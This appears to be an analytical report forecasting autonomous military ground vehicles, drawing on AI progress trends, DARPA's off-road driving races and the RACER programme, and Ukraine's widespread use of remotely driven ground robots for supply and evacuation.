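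Rapid progress in AI software has not yet led to an equally rapid fall in how often Waymo's cars need help. The cars stopped for help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles from April to June and at the same rate from July to September. On METR's trend, software horizons grew by nearly 80% in three months. The comparison is only suggestive, because Waymo was preparing to expand into new territory and remote help may be cheap enough that the company has little reason to reduce it. Collisions per mile fell by roughly 40%.

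### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robotaxis drive on streets that have been mapped in advance, while robot foundation models are an attempt to build robots that can work in unfamiliar places. Developers train one large neural network on pictures, text and recordings of many robots at work, and the network then turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Most of the published evidence concerns robot arms and hands indoors, so it is more relevant to loading and unloading supplies than to crossing a field, but it is some of the best evidence on how well robots generalise.

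In April 2025 Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, and the rest came from other robots and the web. Performance improved as the team added homes, and with about 100 the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This suggests that variety in the training data matters a lot, and that developers may not need to record every place a robot will work.

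Robots succeed much less often at long jobs than at short ones. *Robot Utility Models* (2024), from a team led by New York University researchers, reports 90% success in unfamiliar places on five simple actions, such as opening a drawer or picking up a bag, when the robots could check their own work and retry after a failure. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 longer household chores in a realistic simulation, the winning entry scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores.

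The two results are roughly what one would expect if errors accumulate. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 13-step chore about 25% of the time. An ammunition run has many more steps, and retrying is harder outdoors, where a robot may be unable to back out of a ditch.

Robot developers are short of training data and are collecting more. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours of data on people and machines handling objects and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would add about 520,000 hours in a year, nearly twice the original collection. The shortage of data for training robot hands and arms may therefore ease quickly if investors keep funding the work. Companies have much less commercial reason to record vehicles crossing shell holes, and the recordings from warehouses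 and kitchens don't include an enemy trying to defeat the robot.

Onboard computing looks like a smaller problem. In 2025 Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, described a system that runs entirely on processors inside the robot. A network with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a smaller one with 80 million adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. The same year, Google DeepMind released a robot model that also runs without a network connection and can learn a new task from 50 to 100 demonstrations. These systems are weaker than the largest models in data centres and still need power, cooling and protection from mud, but jamming would not disable them.

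### Whether AI research done by AI will speed up robotics

All these trends come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, robotics may progress much faster over the next three years than it has in the past.

There is evidence that this has begun in AI development itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase due to AI. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

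The assessment led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They count AI researchers as superhuman if a company would rather keep only them than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The most optimistic forecaster in the group had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

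Office work doesn't include physical tasks such as driving off-road, so automating it wouldn't by itself speed up robotics. But much of what holds robots back is software, and automated researchers could improve driving code and sensors, train models that learn from fewer recordings, and build better simulations. If investors came to believe that AI could soon control a capable robot body, they would also pay for large fleets of robots, which would collect the missing data.

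The opposing argument is that software is only part of the job. Suppose an off-road vehicle takes four years to develop, two for writing and training its software and two for building vehicles and driving them on real ground. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the project still takes 2.2 years. Even if the software took no time, the project would take two years, so AI can't more than double the speed of development unless it also shortens the physical work.

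Using more vehicles could probably shorten some of the testing. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 300 successful runs. At one run a night, that would take one vehicle most of a year, but 20 vehicles only 15 nights. Testers would still have to wait for winter, though, and a fleet in Kentucky can't be tested in Ukraine's spring mud. It also takes time to see how an enemy reacts to a new machine. Simulation could replace some of this testing, but AlphaTruck's team lacked the tyre and soil data for it.

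There is a similar disagreement about AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed without more computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later. Robotics has that constraint and others, because an AI researcher can start a thousand software experiments in an afternoon if the processors are free, while a thousand field experiments need vehicles, mechanics and land. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. It is also easy to check whether a robot has crossed a wood, but each check requires a physical trial.

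The two views lead to different expectations for the next three years. The first column below shows what to expect if driving's doubling time stays at 20 months until January 2028 and then falls to six months. The second shows what to expect if it stays at 20 months throughout.

| Year | If automated research carries over to robots | If physical work sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AI does most AI research; robots gain mainly in simulation and laboratories | Software agents pull further ahead; robots improve at about the old rate |
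| 2028 | Robots need far fewer recordings to handle new terrain or a new job | Demonstrations get longer, but field trials keep exposing faults in sensors, cooling and moving parts |
| 2029 | By the end of the year, vehicles go about 26 times as far between interventions as in late 2026 | By the end of the year, they go a little under four times as far |

A carrier that now needs help every 10 km would need it every 37 km on the slower path, and would finish about 76% of 10 km trips unaided. On the faster path, it would need help every 260 km and finish about 96% of those trips unaided. Since 76% could be enough on a dangerous route, the supply task could become feasible by 2030 even if AI does little to speed up robotics. Scouting and combat depend more on the faster path, because the machine must also recognise an enemy who is trying to deceive it, which better driving doesn't help with.

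For now, more evidence supports the slower path. Driving improved far more slowly than programming even while AI research was speeding up, and nobody has yet shown that automated research shortens the testing of a physical machine. But almost all of that evidence comes from before AI could do much research, and even on the faster path, robots would not change much until 2028. The earliest useful sign of the faster path would be a sustained drop in interventions on ground the developers had not seen before. Better demonstration videos would be much weaker evidence, since they are expected on both paths.

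## Off-road driving tests from the DARPA races to 2026

DARPA's off-road driving tests are more direct evidence of whether a supply carrier can cross a wood than software benchmarks or robotaxi mileages. The first, in 2004, was a race across the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize. Vehicles have since become much faster on rough ground, and they no longer need people to pick their exact route. Their progress in reliability is harder to judge, because DARPA tends to announce speeds and distances but not how often a person had to step in.

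### The three races

The 2004 course was 229 km long, and no vehicle finished it. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, about 12 km, before getting stuck on an embankment. In October 2005 DARPA held another race on a 212 km desert course. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, averaging about 31 km/h. For the 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, DARPA moved to the streets of a disused air base, where 11 vehicles had to cover about 97 km among other traffic. Six finished, and Boss won. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) mentions Boss among earlier cars.

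Five of the 23 vehicles in the 2005 race completed the 212 km course, which implies an average of about 140 km between race-ending failures if failures come at random. By that estimate, they were more reliable than DARPA has required any off-road vehicle to be since. However, most of the course followed desert tracks, and two hours before the start DARPA gave each team a file of nearly 3,000 waypoints, roughly one every 70 metres. The vehicles only had to follow a route people had already chosen and avoid obstacles, whereas an ammunition carrier crossing fields at night also has to find its route.

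### How an off-road vehicle drives itself

Many times a second, an autonomous off-road vehicle senses its surroundings, estimates which ground will bear its weight, plans a path, and then steers, accelerates or brakes. Rana and colleagues note that all of this has to run on board, because satellite navigation and communications are often unreliable off road. Enemy jamming would make them less reliable.

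For RACER, its main off-road programme, DARPA fitted buggies with lidar (laser ranging), stereo and infrared cameras, radar, and inertial sensors that measure the vehicle's own movements. Lidar gives accurate distances but only at scattered points. Stereo cameras give a much denser picture. Software works out distances from the small shift between the two images, but the error grows with the square of the distance, so a pair accurate to 10 cm at 10 metres would be out by about 90 cm at 30 metres. Infrared cameras work in the dark, and radar gets through dust but shows little detail. According to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022), each vehicle's sensors produce 4 terabytes of data an hour, or about 9 gigabits a second, which is far more than a battlefield radio can carry.

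The vehicle also has to track its position. Without satellite navigation, its software estimates how far it has moved by comparing successive images and laser scans, and small errors add up. If the estimate drifted by, for example, 1% of the distance travelled, the vehicle would be 100 metres off after 10 km. That is enough to miss a platoon in a wood at night, unless the vehicle can correct its estimate using a landmark.

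Next, the software combines the measurements into a grid map of the surrounding ground and gives each square a score, which is high for ground that is slow or dangerous to cross. The simplest scores depend only on shape, such as height, slope and roughness. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020) describes earlier military vehicles as relying mainly on this method, with settings that engineers tuned by hand, and puts their average speed in complex terrain at no more than 2.5 metres a second (9 km/h). Because tall grass can have the same outline as a wall, and a bog can be as flat as a firm track, newer software also uses neural networks to recognise what the ground is made of. There is more to recognise off road than on a road, with hundreds of classes of obstacle by DARPA's count.

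RACER's software also uses what it has already measured to predict the ground its sensors can't reach. *RACER's finish line* (DARPA, 2026) compares this to a driver who doesn't brake at the top of every hill, because roads seldom end there. When the prediction is uncertain, the vehicle drives more cautiously. Predicting the ground ahead allows higher speeds, but it works best on ordinary ground, and an enemy can dig a trench just behind a crest.

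The software plans a path by adding up terrain penalties along many possible routes and choosing the route with the lowest total. Suppose open ground has a penalty of 1 per metre and thick brush has a penalty of 5. Crossing 10 metres of brush totals 50, while a 30-metre detour over open ground totals 30, so the vehicle goes round. If the software wrongly rates the brush at 2, crossing it totals only 20, so the vehicle drives straight through and hits any obstacles inside it. Most systems plan a coarse route for the whole trip and keep revising a detailed path for the next few seconds.

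The control software then turns the path into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes. One common method, model predictive control, simulates possible sequences of commands over the next few seconds, carries out the start of the best one, and repeats. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) uses this method to steer a vehicle close to the point of rolling over. Speed matters a lot because the sideways force in a bend quadruples when speed doubles. The researchers tried the method on a full-size military buggy at 5 metres a second, but the buggy relied on a satellite receiver that took corrections over a data link, and jamming could have cut off both the satellite signal and the link.

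Vehicles can also produce their own training data, without anyone having to label it. When a vehicle crosses a patch of ground, its sensors record how much it shook or slipped. The software can match that record to a picture of the same patch taken a few seconds earlier, from further away, and train a network to predict shaking or slipping from the picture. Stanley used a simpler, related method in 2005. Its lasers identified smooth ground up to about 22 metres ahead, and its software then looked for ground of a similar colour in the camera image, out to about 70 metres.

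A vehicle that learns this way collects examples only from ground it has driven on, so it gets many examples of short grass and almost none of the inside of a ditch. The speed of learning also matters. When DARPA (2020) launched RACER, the programme's manager, Stuart Young, wanted software that would tune its own settings in real time. RACER achieved retraining in one day, which would help a unit arriving in a new country, but not a carrier that reaches unfamiliar mud halfway through a trip.

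### Ground that still causes trouble

In 2020 DARPA listed the features of natural ground that simulators needed to reproduce better, including soft soil, vegetation, slopes, holes, and the depth and flow of water. Many of these features are also hard for a vehicle's sensors and software to handle.

| Hazard | What goes wrong | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Tall grass | Laser pulses bounce off the stems, so the software may treat a field as a wall; grass also hides rocks and stumps | Recognising grass by its appearance; driving slowly |
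| Water | The surface reflects the sky and scatters laser pulses away, so the software can't tell how deep it is | Infrared cameras; a detour; a known crossing point |
| Dust and smoke | Particles block cameras and reflect laser pulses, which hides real obstacles and creates false ones | Radar; wider gaps between vehicles |
| Side slopes | The vehicle slides or tips over, especially with a high load | Better slope estimates; lower speed |
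| Ditches and holes | The near edge hides most of the gap until the vehicle is close | Sensors mounted higher; lower speed |

Ditches, which engineers call negative obstacles, are hard to detect partly because of geometry. When a sensor 2 metres above the ground is 30 metres from a ditch 1 metre wide, the near edge hides all but the top 7 cm of the far wall. From 10 metres away, the visible strip is 20 cm deep and takes up about eight times as much of the sensor's vertical view. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers the 20 metres between these positions in under two seconds. Driving slowly gives the software more time to detect the ditch, but the enemy also has longer to notice the vehicle.

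None of these hazards stops a vehicle every time. In 2022 Carnegie Mellon University described its RACER vehicle speeding through high grass, bouncing over ruts and avoiding ditches, lakes and steep hillsides. An army would also need to know how often the vehicle fails at each hazard, and how much more often it fails when hazards combine, as when wet grass covers a ditch.

### What RACER aimed for and achieved

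DARPA wanted software good enough that only sensors, mechanics and safety would limit a vehicle's speed. The practical standard was keeping up with an M1 Abrams tank. DARPA chose teams from Carnegie Mellon, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington, and gave all three the same type of vehicle with the same sensors and computers, so that differences in performance would come mainly from their software.

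The courses crossed natural ground without trails. Each team got coordinates for the course boundaries, some waypoints and the finish. Teams could use a 1:50,000 topographic map, which would show a wood but not most ditches. They could not use maps from earlier runs. Satellite positions were accurate only to within 10 metres and were not always available. DARPA planned for dusk, moderate dust and rain, and light fog, but only "possibly" for night, when the ammunition carrier would have to work.

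| | Length of course or run | Average speed | Average distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 target | About 5 km | 18 km/h | 2 km |
| Third experiment, March 2023 | About 6 to 18 km | 16 km/h | Not given in DARPA's announcement |
| Phase 2 target | 15 to 30 km or more | 29 km/h | 10 km |

In RACER's first experiment, in 2022, vehicles made more than 40 runs of about 3 km each on six desert courses, at up to 32 km/h, according to Army Technology. DARPA then moved the tests to Camp Roberts in California. *RACER’s Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (DARPA, 2022) describes the larger and steeper hills there as the new difficulty.

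The third experiment was the first with nobody aboard, though a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports more than 55 driverless runs at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert, with top speeds of about 40 km/h. The 12 vehicles covered 396 km in 24.6 hours. They averaged 16 km/h, nearly twice what DARPA gave as the limit for earlier military vehicles but slightly below the phase's target, which the best team may have met. The runs averaged little more than 7 km, so most were near the short end of the range. Young said the teams had needed less interaction with the vehicles than before.

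In RACER's second phase, DARPA added a 12-ton, 6-metre-long tracked vehicle and tested it in Texas (DARPA, *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion*, 2024). The change was an important test because a tracked vehicle turns by running its tracks at different speeds and handles quite differently from a buggy. DARPA wanted software that could drive any ground vehicle with suitable sensors, and says RACER delivered it.

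DARPA held eight experiments, the last at Fort Irwin. Its closing announcement in January 2026 describes vehicles that navigate complex terrain without human intervention, satellite navigation or mapped routes, at "mission-relevant speeds". It gives no final average speed or distance between interventions, so it doesn't show whether RACER met its second target. A vehicle that exactly met that target, with one intervention every 10 km, would finish only 37% of 10 km trips without intervention. At the first target, one every 2 km, it would finish fewer than 1%.

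### The arithmetic of reliability

These percentages come from the same formula as in the ammunition example, with every stretch of ground treated as equally risky. The formula can be derived by dividing a trip of *d* km into *n* short pieces. If a vehicle needs an intervention every *m* km on average, each piece has a *d*/(*nm*) chance of needing one. The chance that no piece does is (1 − *d*/(*nm*))^*n*, which approaches e^(−*d*/*m*) as the pieces get shorter.

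For example, a vehicle that needs help every 20 km on average has a 61% chance of finishing a 10 km trip unaided. If a platoon needs five loads and five such vehicles set out, the chance that all five arrive unaided is 0.61⁵, or about 8%. To raise that chance to 95%, each vehicle would have to average about 975 km between interventions, compared with 195 km for a single vehicle to have a 95% chance of arriving.

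The 8% figure holds only if the vehicles fail independently. Five carriers with the same software on the same track will tend to get stuck at the same ditch. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all five arrive would rise to 61%, but the chance that at least one arrives would fall from 99% to 61%. A commander who needs only some of the vehicles to arrive would therefore do better to send them by different routes.

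Showing that a vehicle is reliable enough takes more driving than a typical demonstration includes. To be 95% confident that a vehicle averages at least 195 km between interventions, testers need about 585 km of driving without one. That is three times the target average, and a vehicle that only just met the target would complete it without an intervention about 5% of the time (e^(−3)). If the vehicle needs one intervention during the test, the required distance rises to about 925 km. Even if RACER's third experiment had needed no interventions, its 396 km would have shown only that the vehicles averaged at least 132 km between interventions, and that figure would have combined results from different teams' software.

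Yet one vehicle could cover 585 km in 37 hours at 16 km/h, so a team with a vehicle this good could show it within a week, at least for one kind of ground in one season. If nobody publishes such a result for years, that will be mild evidence that the vehicles aren't good enough yet, though armies have reasons to keep these figures secret.

The formula is least accurate when problems cluster at one kind of obstacle. A carrier that gets stuck only at streams, at about two in every nine, also has a 61% chance of finishing a 10 km route with two streams. It always finishes a route with no streams, but finishes one with six less than a quarter of the time. An average from the Mojave Desert, where streams are rare, could therefore be badly wrong for wet farmland in Europe. Testers also have to define an intervention strictly. In the rollover trial, operators could end a run by taking full control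 but could not help the vehicle in any smaller way, so failures were easy to count.

### What soldiers and companies took from RACER

Army engineers used the heavy RACER vehicle for mine clearing at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025. It towed a launcher whose rocket drags a line of explosives across a minefield to blast a lane through it. According to the defence publication Janes, a general had invited DARPA to join the exercise in late 2024, and the vehicle had never towed a trailer before. The job suits a robot because it is short and extremely dangerous for a crew, but soldiers still have to learn to use the vehicle. In the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*, Rinaldi, who took part in the training, says that no matter how good a tool is, it won't be effective in the hands of soldiers who have never used it.

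The scouting exercise a month later is better evidence about the battlefield. The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy against Army units training at Fort Irwin, sent RACER buggies with surveillance equipment on long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise with soldiers on both sides. Young said a robot could now do work that would otherwise take human scouts 12 or 15 km into enemy territory, and a sergeant said the system was working very well. But DARPA gives no figures for how many targets the buggies found, how many reports were wrong or how often the other side spotted them. DARPA had also been testing the software at Fort Irwin since 2022, so the exercise is weak evidence about unfamiliar ground.

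The Marine Corps was less prominent, but its representatives attended the third experiment along with the Army's, and DARPA names it as a partner in testing the software.

Field AI grew out of the research team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and Overland AI grew out of the one at the University of Washington. Overland AI sells the ULTRA vehicle, which paratroopers tested for carrying mortar supplies during a multinational exercise in 2025. Army Times (2025) reports that it carries up to 450 kg and can travel about 160 km at 32 km/h, depending on the ground. That is ample for a 10 km ammunition run, so payload and range no longer limit the supply task.

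Overland AI also says its vehicles got past earth banks, anti-vehicle ditches, tank walls and minefields during live exercises (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise*). People built these obstacles to stop vehicles, so they are more relevant than rocks and bushes. One vehicle also laid munitions to block an enemy's advance. But Overland AI sells these vehicles and has an incentive to describe the successful runs, and its account doesn't establish how often the vehicles got stuck.

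### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

On October 15, 2026, DARPA tested four RACER vehicles as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. The site was chosen partly because its terrain is more like Europe's than the Mojave's is. US European Command requested the test, according to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), but Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies. The aim was to find out whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate an enemy.

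An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the team to investigate. One vehicle climbed a hill while the other three waited. About halfway up, it detected a possible target, stopped and waited for instructions. Two others moved up to support it, then a simulated rocket hit a target about 270 metres away. The lead vehicle also carried a drone that could inspect a target or carry a munition, according to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the test.

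The vehicles did the driving and detection themselves, while a person chose where to send them and decided whether to attack. One operator supervised all four vehicles, far fewer people than the four per robot that the National Research Council had expected in 2002 if perception didn't improve. However, the council's figure included maintenance staff, and an experiment like this one usually has plenty of engineers nearby.

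The satellite images made the vehicle's search much easier. Suppose its software flags 90% of real guns and 1% of everything else (both illustrative figures). In a wide area with 1,000 objects, two of them guns, it will find about two guns and raise about ten false alarms, so only 15% of its reports will be right. If a satellite image narrows the search to a spot with 20 objects, one of them a gun, 83% of the same software's reports will be right. An army with up-to-date satellite images might therefore find such a scout useful years before an army without them.

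The test also depended on communications, because the operator had to send the vehicles out, receive their reports and send the order to fire. Neither Campbell and Slayton nor 商傳媒 mentions jamming or a live opponent who moved, hid or fired back. If jamming had begun after the vehicles set out, they could probably have kept driving, but nobody could have reviewed what they found or approved an attack.

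DARPA planned another test for December 2026 to get feedback from soldiers. It also thinks the vehicles could carry food and ammunition and evacuate the wounded.

### Tests with little or no enemy

The tests are most relevant to the supply task, which is mostly driving. They show that vehicles can cross several kinds of rough ground at a useful speed without a driver, and that their software can navigate without satellites. It remains unclear whether a loaded carrier can do this for 10 km at night, and succeed often enough to be worth sending. A jammer wouldn't necessarily stop a vehicle that relies only on its onboard systems, but the carrier would still have to avoid being seen.

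Researchers have started to work on keeping robots hidden. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that worked with the Army on the problem, describes a demonstration in which a team of robots had to reach a location without being detected by opposing forces. The robots started with limited information about the ground and the threats, and changed their plans as they learned more. Their software modelled which places an enemy could observe and searched for routes with less exposure. Visibility becomes another penalty in the cost map, so the vehicle may choose worse ground to stay out of sight. A carrier that hides well will therefore probably need help more often than it did in tests on easier routes.

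Driving tests cover only part of the scouting task. The opponents in the Fort Irwin exercise could react, but a proper test would count missed targets and false alarms against soldiers trying to fool the software with camouflage nets and dummies. The combat task has hardly been tested. Delivering a mine-clearing charge is useful in combat, but it doesn't involve choosing whom to attack, and at Fort Knox a person made that choice.

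DARPA now has a programme, separate from RACER, that addresses deception, one of the problems that worried Kott and Stump. It is called SABER. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop tools for SABER and take part in field tests of how well battlefield AI on the ground and in the air withstands deliberate attacks. If the work keeps to schedule, it will finish in about mid-2028, leaving a year and a half before 2030 to fix any weaknesses the tests reveal and retest the vehicles.

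## Ground robots in Ukraine

DARPA measured how well vehicles drive themselves when they are not under fire. In Ukraine, ground robots make more than 7,000 trips a week across land under constant enemy drone surveillance, but people drive nearly all of them by remote control. These robots are useful without autonomy, so a forecast that assumes armies will want ground robots only once they can drive themselves can be badly wrong.

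### How many there are and what they do

Jorge Rivero, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 2,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, planned in April 2026 to contract 25,000 in the first half of the year. The plan for the whole year was 50,000. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026) reports that the government had contracted a little over 22,000 by the summer. Most were for supply, followed by engineering and then combat. The ministry said only that it had delivered "thousands".

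The same ministry has published monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions. The figures up to August come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026), October's from Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), and November's from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*.

| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
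| January | 7,511 |
| March | 9,072 |
| May | 14,059 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |
| November | 31,769 |

Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software. After specialists check the entry, the unit earns points that it can spend on drones and other equipment. This gives units a good reason to log every success, but the totals exclude failed missions.

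The number of units using robots also rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). That works out at 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the growth in missions over that period came from more units taking part. Some of the added units may already have been using robots and only started to report it.

The working fleet may be much smaller than the number of robots purchased. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a soldier whose unit sent one Termit robot on 18 trips in a month. At that rate, about 1,750 robots could have made all of October's trips. Many of the other purchased robots are presumably lost, under repair, waiting for parts or used much less.

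The monthly totals leave out combat missions, so they don't show how much of the fighting robots do. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat, according to Bidochko, leaving roughly 3% for laying mines and everything else. Evacuations are probably a small part of the total. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that when the ministry began to verify missions in December 2025, it counted 4,300 supply trips and about 60 evacuations. An army officer quoted in The Strategist's *Ground robots are transforming battle-casualty evacuation in Ukraine* had earlier put supply and evacuation together at only 47%. The officer may have been counting differently, or units may have experimented more in 2025.

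Some of the most quoted figures have changed as people repeated them. Rivero writes that robots *have* reduced casualties by up to 30%, citing the Ukrainian General Staff. Bidochko traces a figure of 30% to a 2024 General Staff model, which estimated how much systematic use of robots *could* reduce casualties in the units they support. Rivero also says that robots handle 80% of supply work in the 3rd Assault Brigade, while Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) applies the same percentage to front-line supply in general.

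Russia uses ground robots for much the same jobs as Ukraine does. The Ukrainian research centre StateWatch identified 32 Russian models and found at least 20 of them in combat, UNITED24 Media reports. Samuel Bendett of the Center for a New American Security told Asia Times that Russia probably has fewer at the front than Ukraine, partly because of poorer communications. Ukraine's counts of Russian losses conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) notes that the General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 is only 3,213. The larger number may include robots that were damaged or hit more than once.

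### How people control them

Drivers sit in shelters some way behind the front and steer with small joysticks. Their commands reach the robot by radio, Starlink satellite internet, fibre-optic cable, or an aerial relay drone. Bidochko says that many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 km through the area under drone attack. Starlink has become the army's standard way to control robots remotely, although units have to install the terminals themselves, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*.

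In Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication the most important and most difficult problem. Buildings and tree lines block signals, and Russia jams them. The trade site Robot Today says range stopped being a constraint once small Starlink terminals became available in early 2025, but Rivero says the terminals sometimes provide as little as 10 megabits a second, which makes for poor video.

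Driving a robot by video is hard even over a good link. Rivero operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013 and once spent nearly 40 minutes getting it down a shallow ravine. The robot had four cameras, but none showed the ground its tracks were about to touch, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them. A remote driver can therefore miss a ditch for much the same reason an autonomous vehicle can.

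Very little of this is autonomous. According to Bidochko, most systems described as autonomous follow a preset route or avoid trivial obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. This is one maker's rough guess and doesn't seem to be limited to ground vehicles, but makers seldom have a reason to understate how advanced the technology is.

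Returning home after losing the signal would be one of the most useful autonomous functions, but it isn't yet standard. Beskrestnov says that a robot that loses its signal either stops or moves uncontrolled. Target recognition is further along. DevDroid sells software that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators notice people and movement at longer range, though a person still decides whether to shoot.

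### How often they fail

Tamar Jacoby's *The Next Big Thing in the Ukraine War* (Washington Monthly, 2026) describes a mission she watched from the operations room of NC-13, a strike unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade. At midnight, three small robots packed with explosives set out for a Russian bunker at a fast walking pace. Three operators steered them over Starlink, while a navigator and a commander beside them called out "right, left, right". After five hours, when the robots had covered most of the route, the lead operator saw something worrying near a line of trees and backed the robot up towards the other two. A Russian drone then hit two of the robots at once, and the explosion destroyed the third.

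NC-13 says that 75% of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions. Other units report very different results:

| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NC-13 | Robots that completed their mission | 75% |
| A company in the 92nd Assault Brigade, 2025 | Robots lost in 60 missions | 2 |
| A Ukrainian officer quoted by the Lowy Institute | Trips that failed to arrive, in some conditions | 4 in 5 |
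| A medical company commander | Robots used to evacuate one soldier in an early large operation | About 4 |
| The robot maker Tencore, late 2025 | Robots lost by one brigade | 2 to 5 a day |

These figures measure different things. A robot can deliver its load and be destroyed on the way back, or fail to reach its destination but still return. The worst result may come from unusually hard missions, since The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield* mentions a battalion whose robots failed to reach wounded soldiers. Units are also more likely to publish results they are proud of.

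Tencore's figure can be used to roughly estimate the loss rate on supply trips. The 3rd Assault Brigade was moving 300 tons a month by robot in January 2026. At 250 kg a load, the middle of the range in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026), that takes about 1,200 trips a month, or 40 a day. If Tencore's customer made as many trips, it was losing a robot on 5–12% of them. It quite likely made fewer, which would make the loss rate higher.

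Rivero says Russian drones destroy most of the robots Ukraine loses. The 92nd Brigade's company lost one of its two robots to a drone and the other to operator error. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, who commands the medical company, describes how about 15 drones and artillery attacked one robot. He also mentions obstacles such as mud, rivers, fallen trees and a bomb crater about 5 metres deep. Soldiers complained that driving triggered the safety cut-off switch on some foreign-made robots, and that radio controls stopped working when a friendly drone flew past.

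These causes overlap. If a robot loses its link, it stops in the open, where a drone finds it. The unit might record this as a loss to a drone, although a robot able to drive itself to cover could have survived. Without a count of how many losses begin with a failed link, it is hard to say how much autonomy would help.

### When a robot that often gets lost is worth sending

Suppose a platoon needs 250 kg of ammunition, and a commander can send either one robot or soldiers on foot carrying 20 kg each. The soldiers would have to make 13 trips in total. A robot costs about $20,000, the midpoint of the $10,000–30,000 range that Small Wars Journal gives for an armed one.

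Let *q* be the share of trips on which the unit loses the robot, and assume for simplicity that it always loses the load too. The unit then loses *q*/(1 − *q*) robots for every load it delivers. Let *r* be each soldier's risk of death or serious injury on one trip, and *k* the number of robots the commander would give up to prevent one such casualty. Sending robots is the better choice if

*q*/(1 − *q*) < 12.5 · *r* · *k*

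The table below assumes that the commander would give up 20 robots, or $400,000 of equipment.

| Risk to each soldier per trip | Highest robot loss rate worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 71% |
| 1 in 20 | 93% |

So the same robot can be a waste of money on one route and worth sending on another. In practice, commanders have accepted heavy losses of robots. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, whose rescuers lost six robots before a seventh brought him back.

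The formula leaves out time, which matters to a platoon running short of supplies. At a 71% loss rate, getting a load through takes three or four attempts on average, and the Termit's 18 trips averaged about five hours each. Sending several robots at once would be quicker, but NC-13's three robots show how one drone can destroy a whole group.

It also leaves out other ways to deliver loads. Trucks are nearly unusable near the front, but heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. Ground robots are more attractive for heavy or awkward loads, such as timber for bunkers and wounded soldiers. If aerial drones could carry those cheaply, demand for ground robots would fall even if the robots kept improving.

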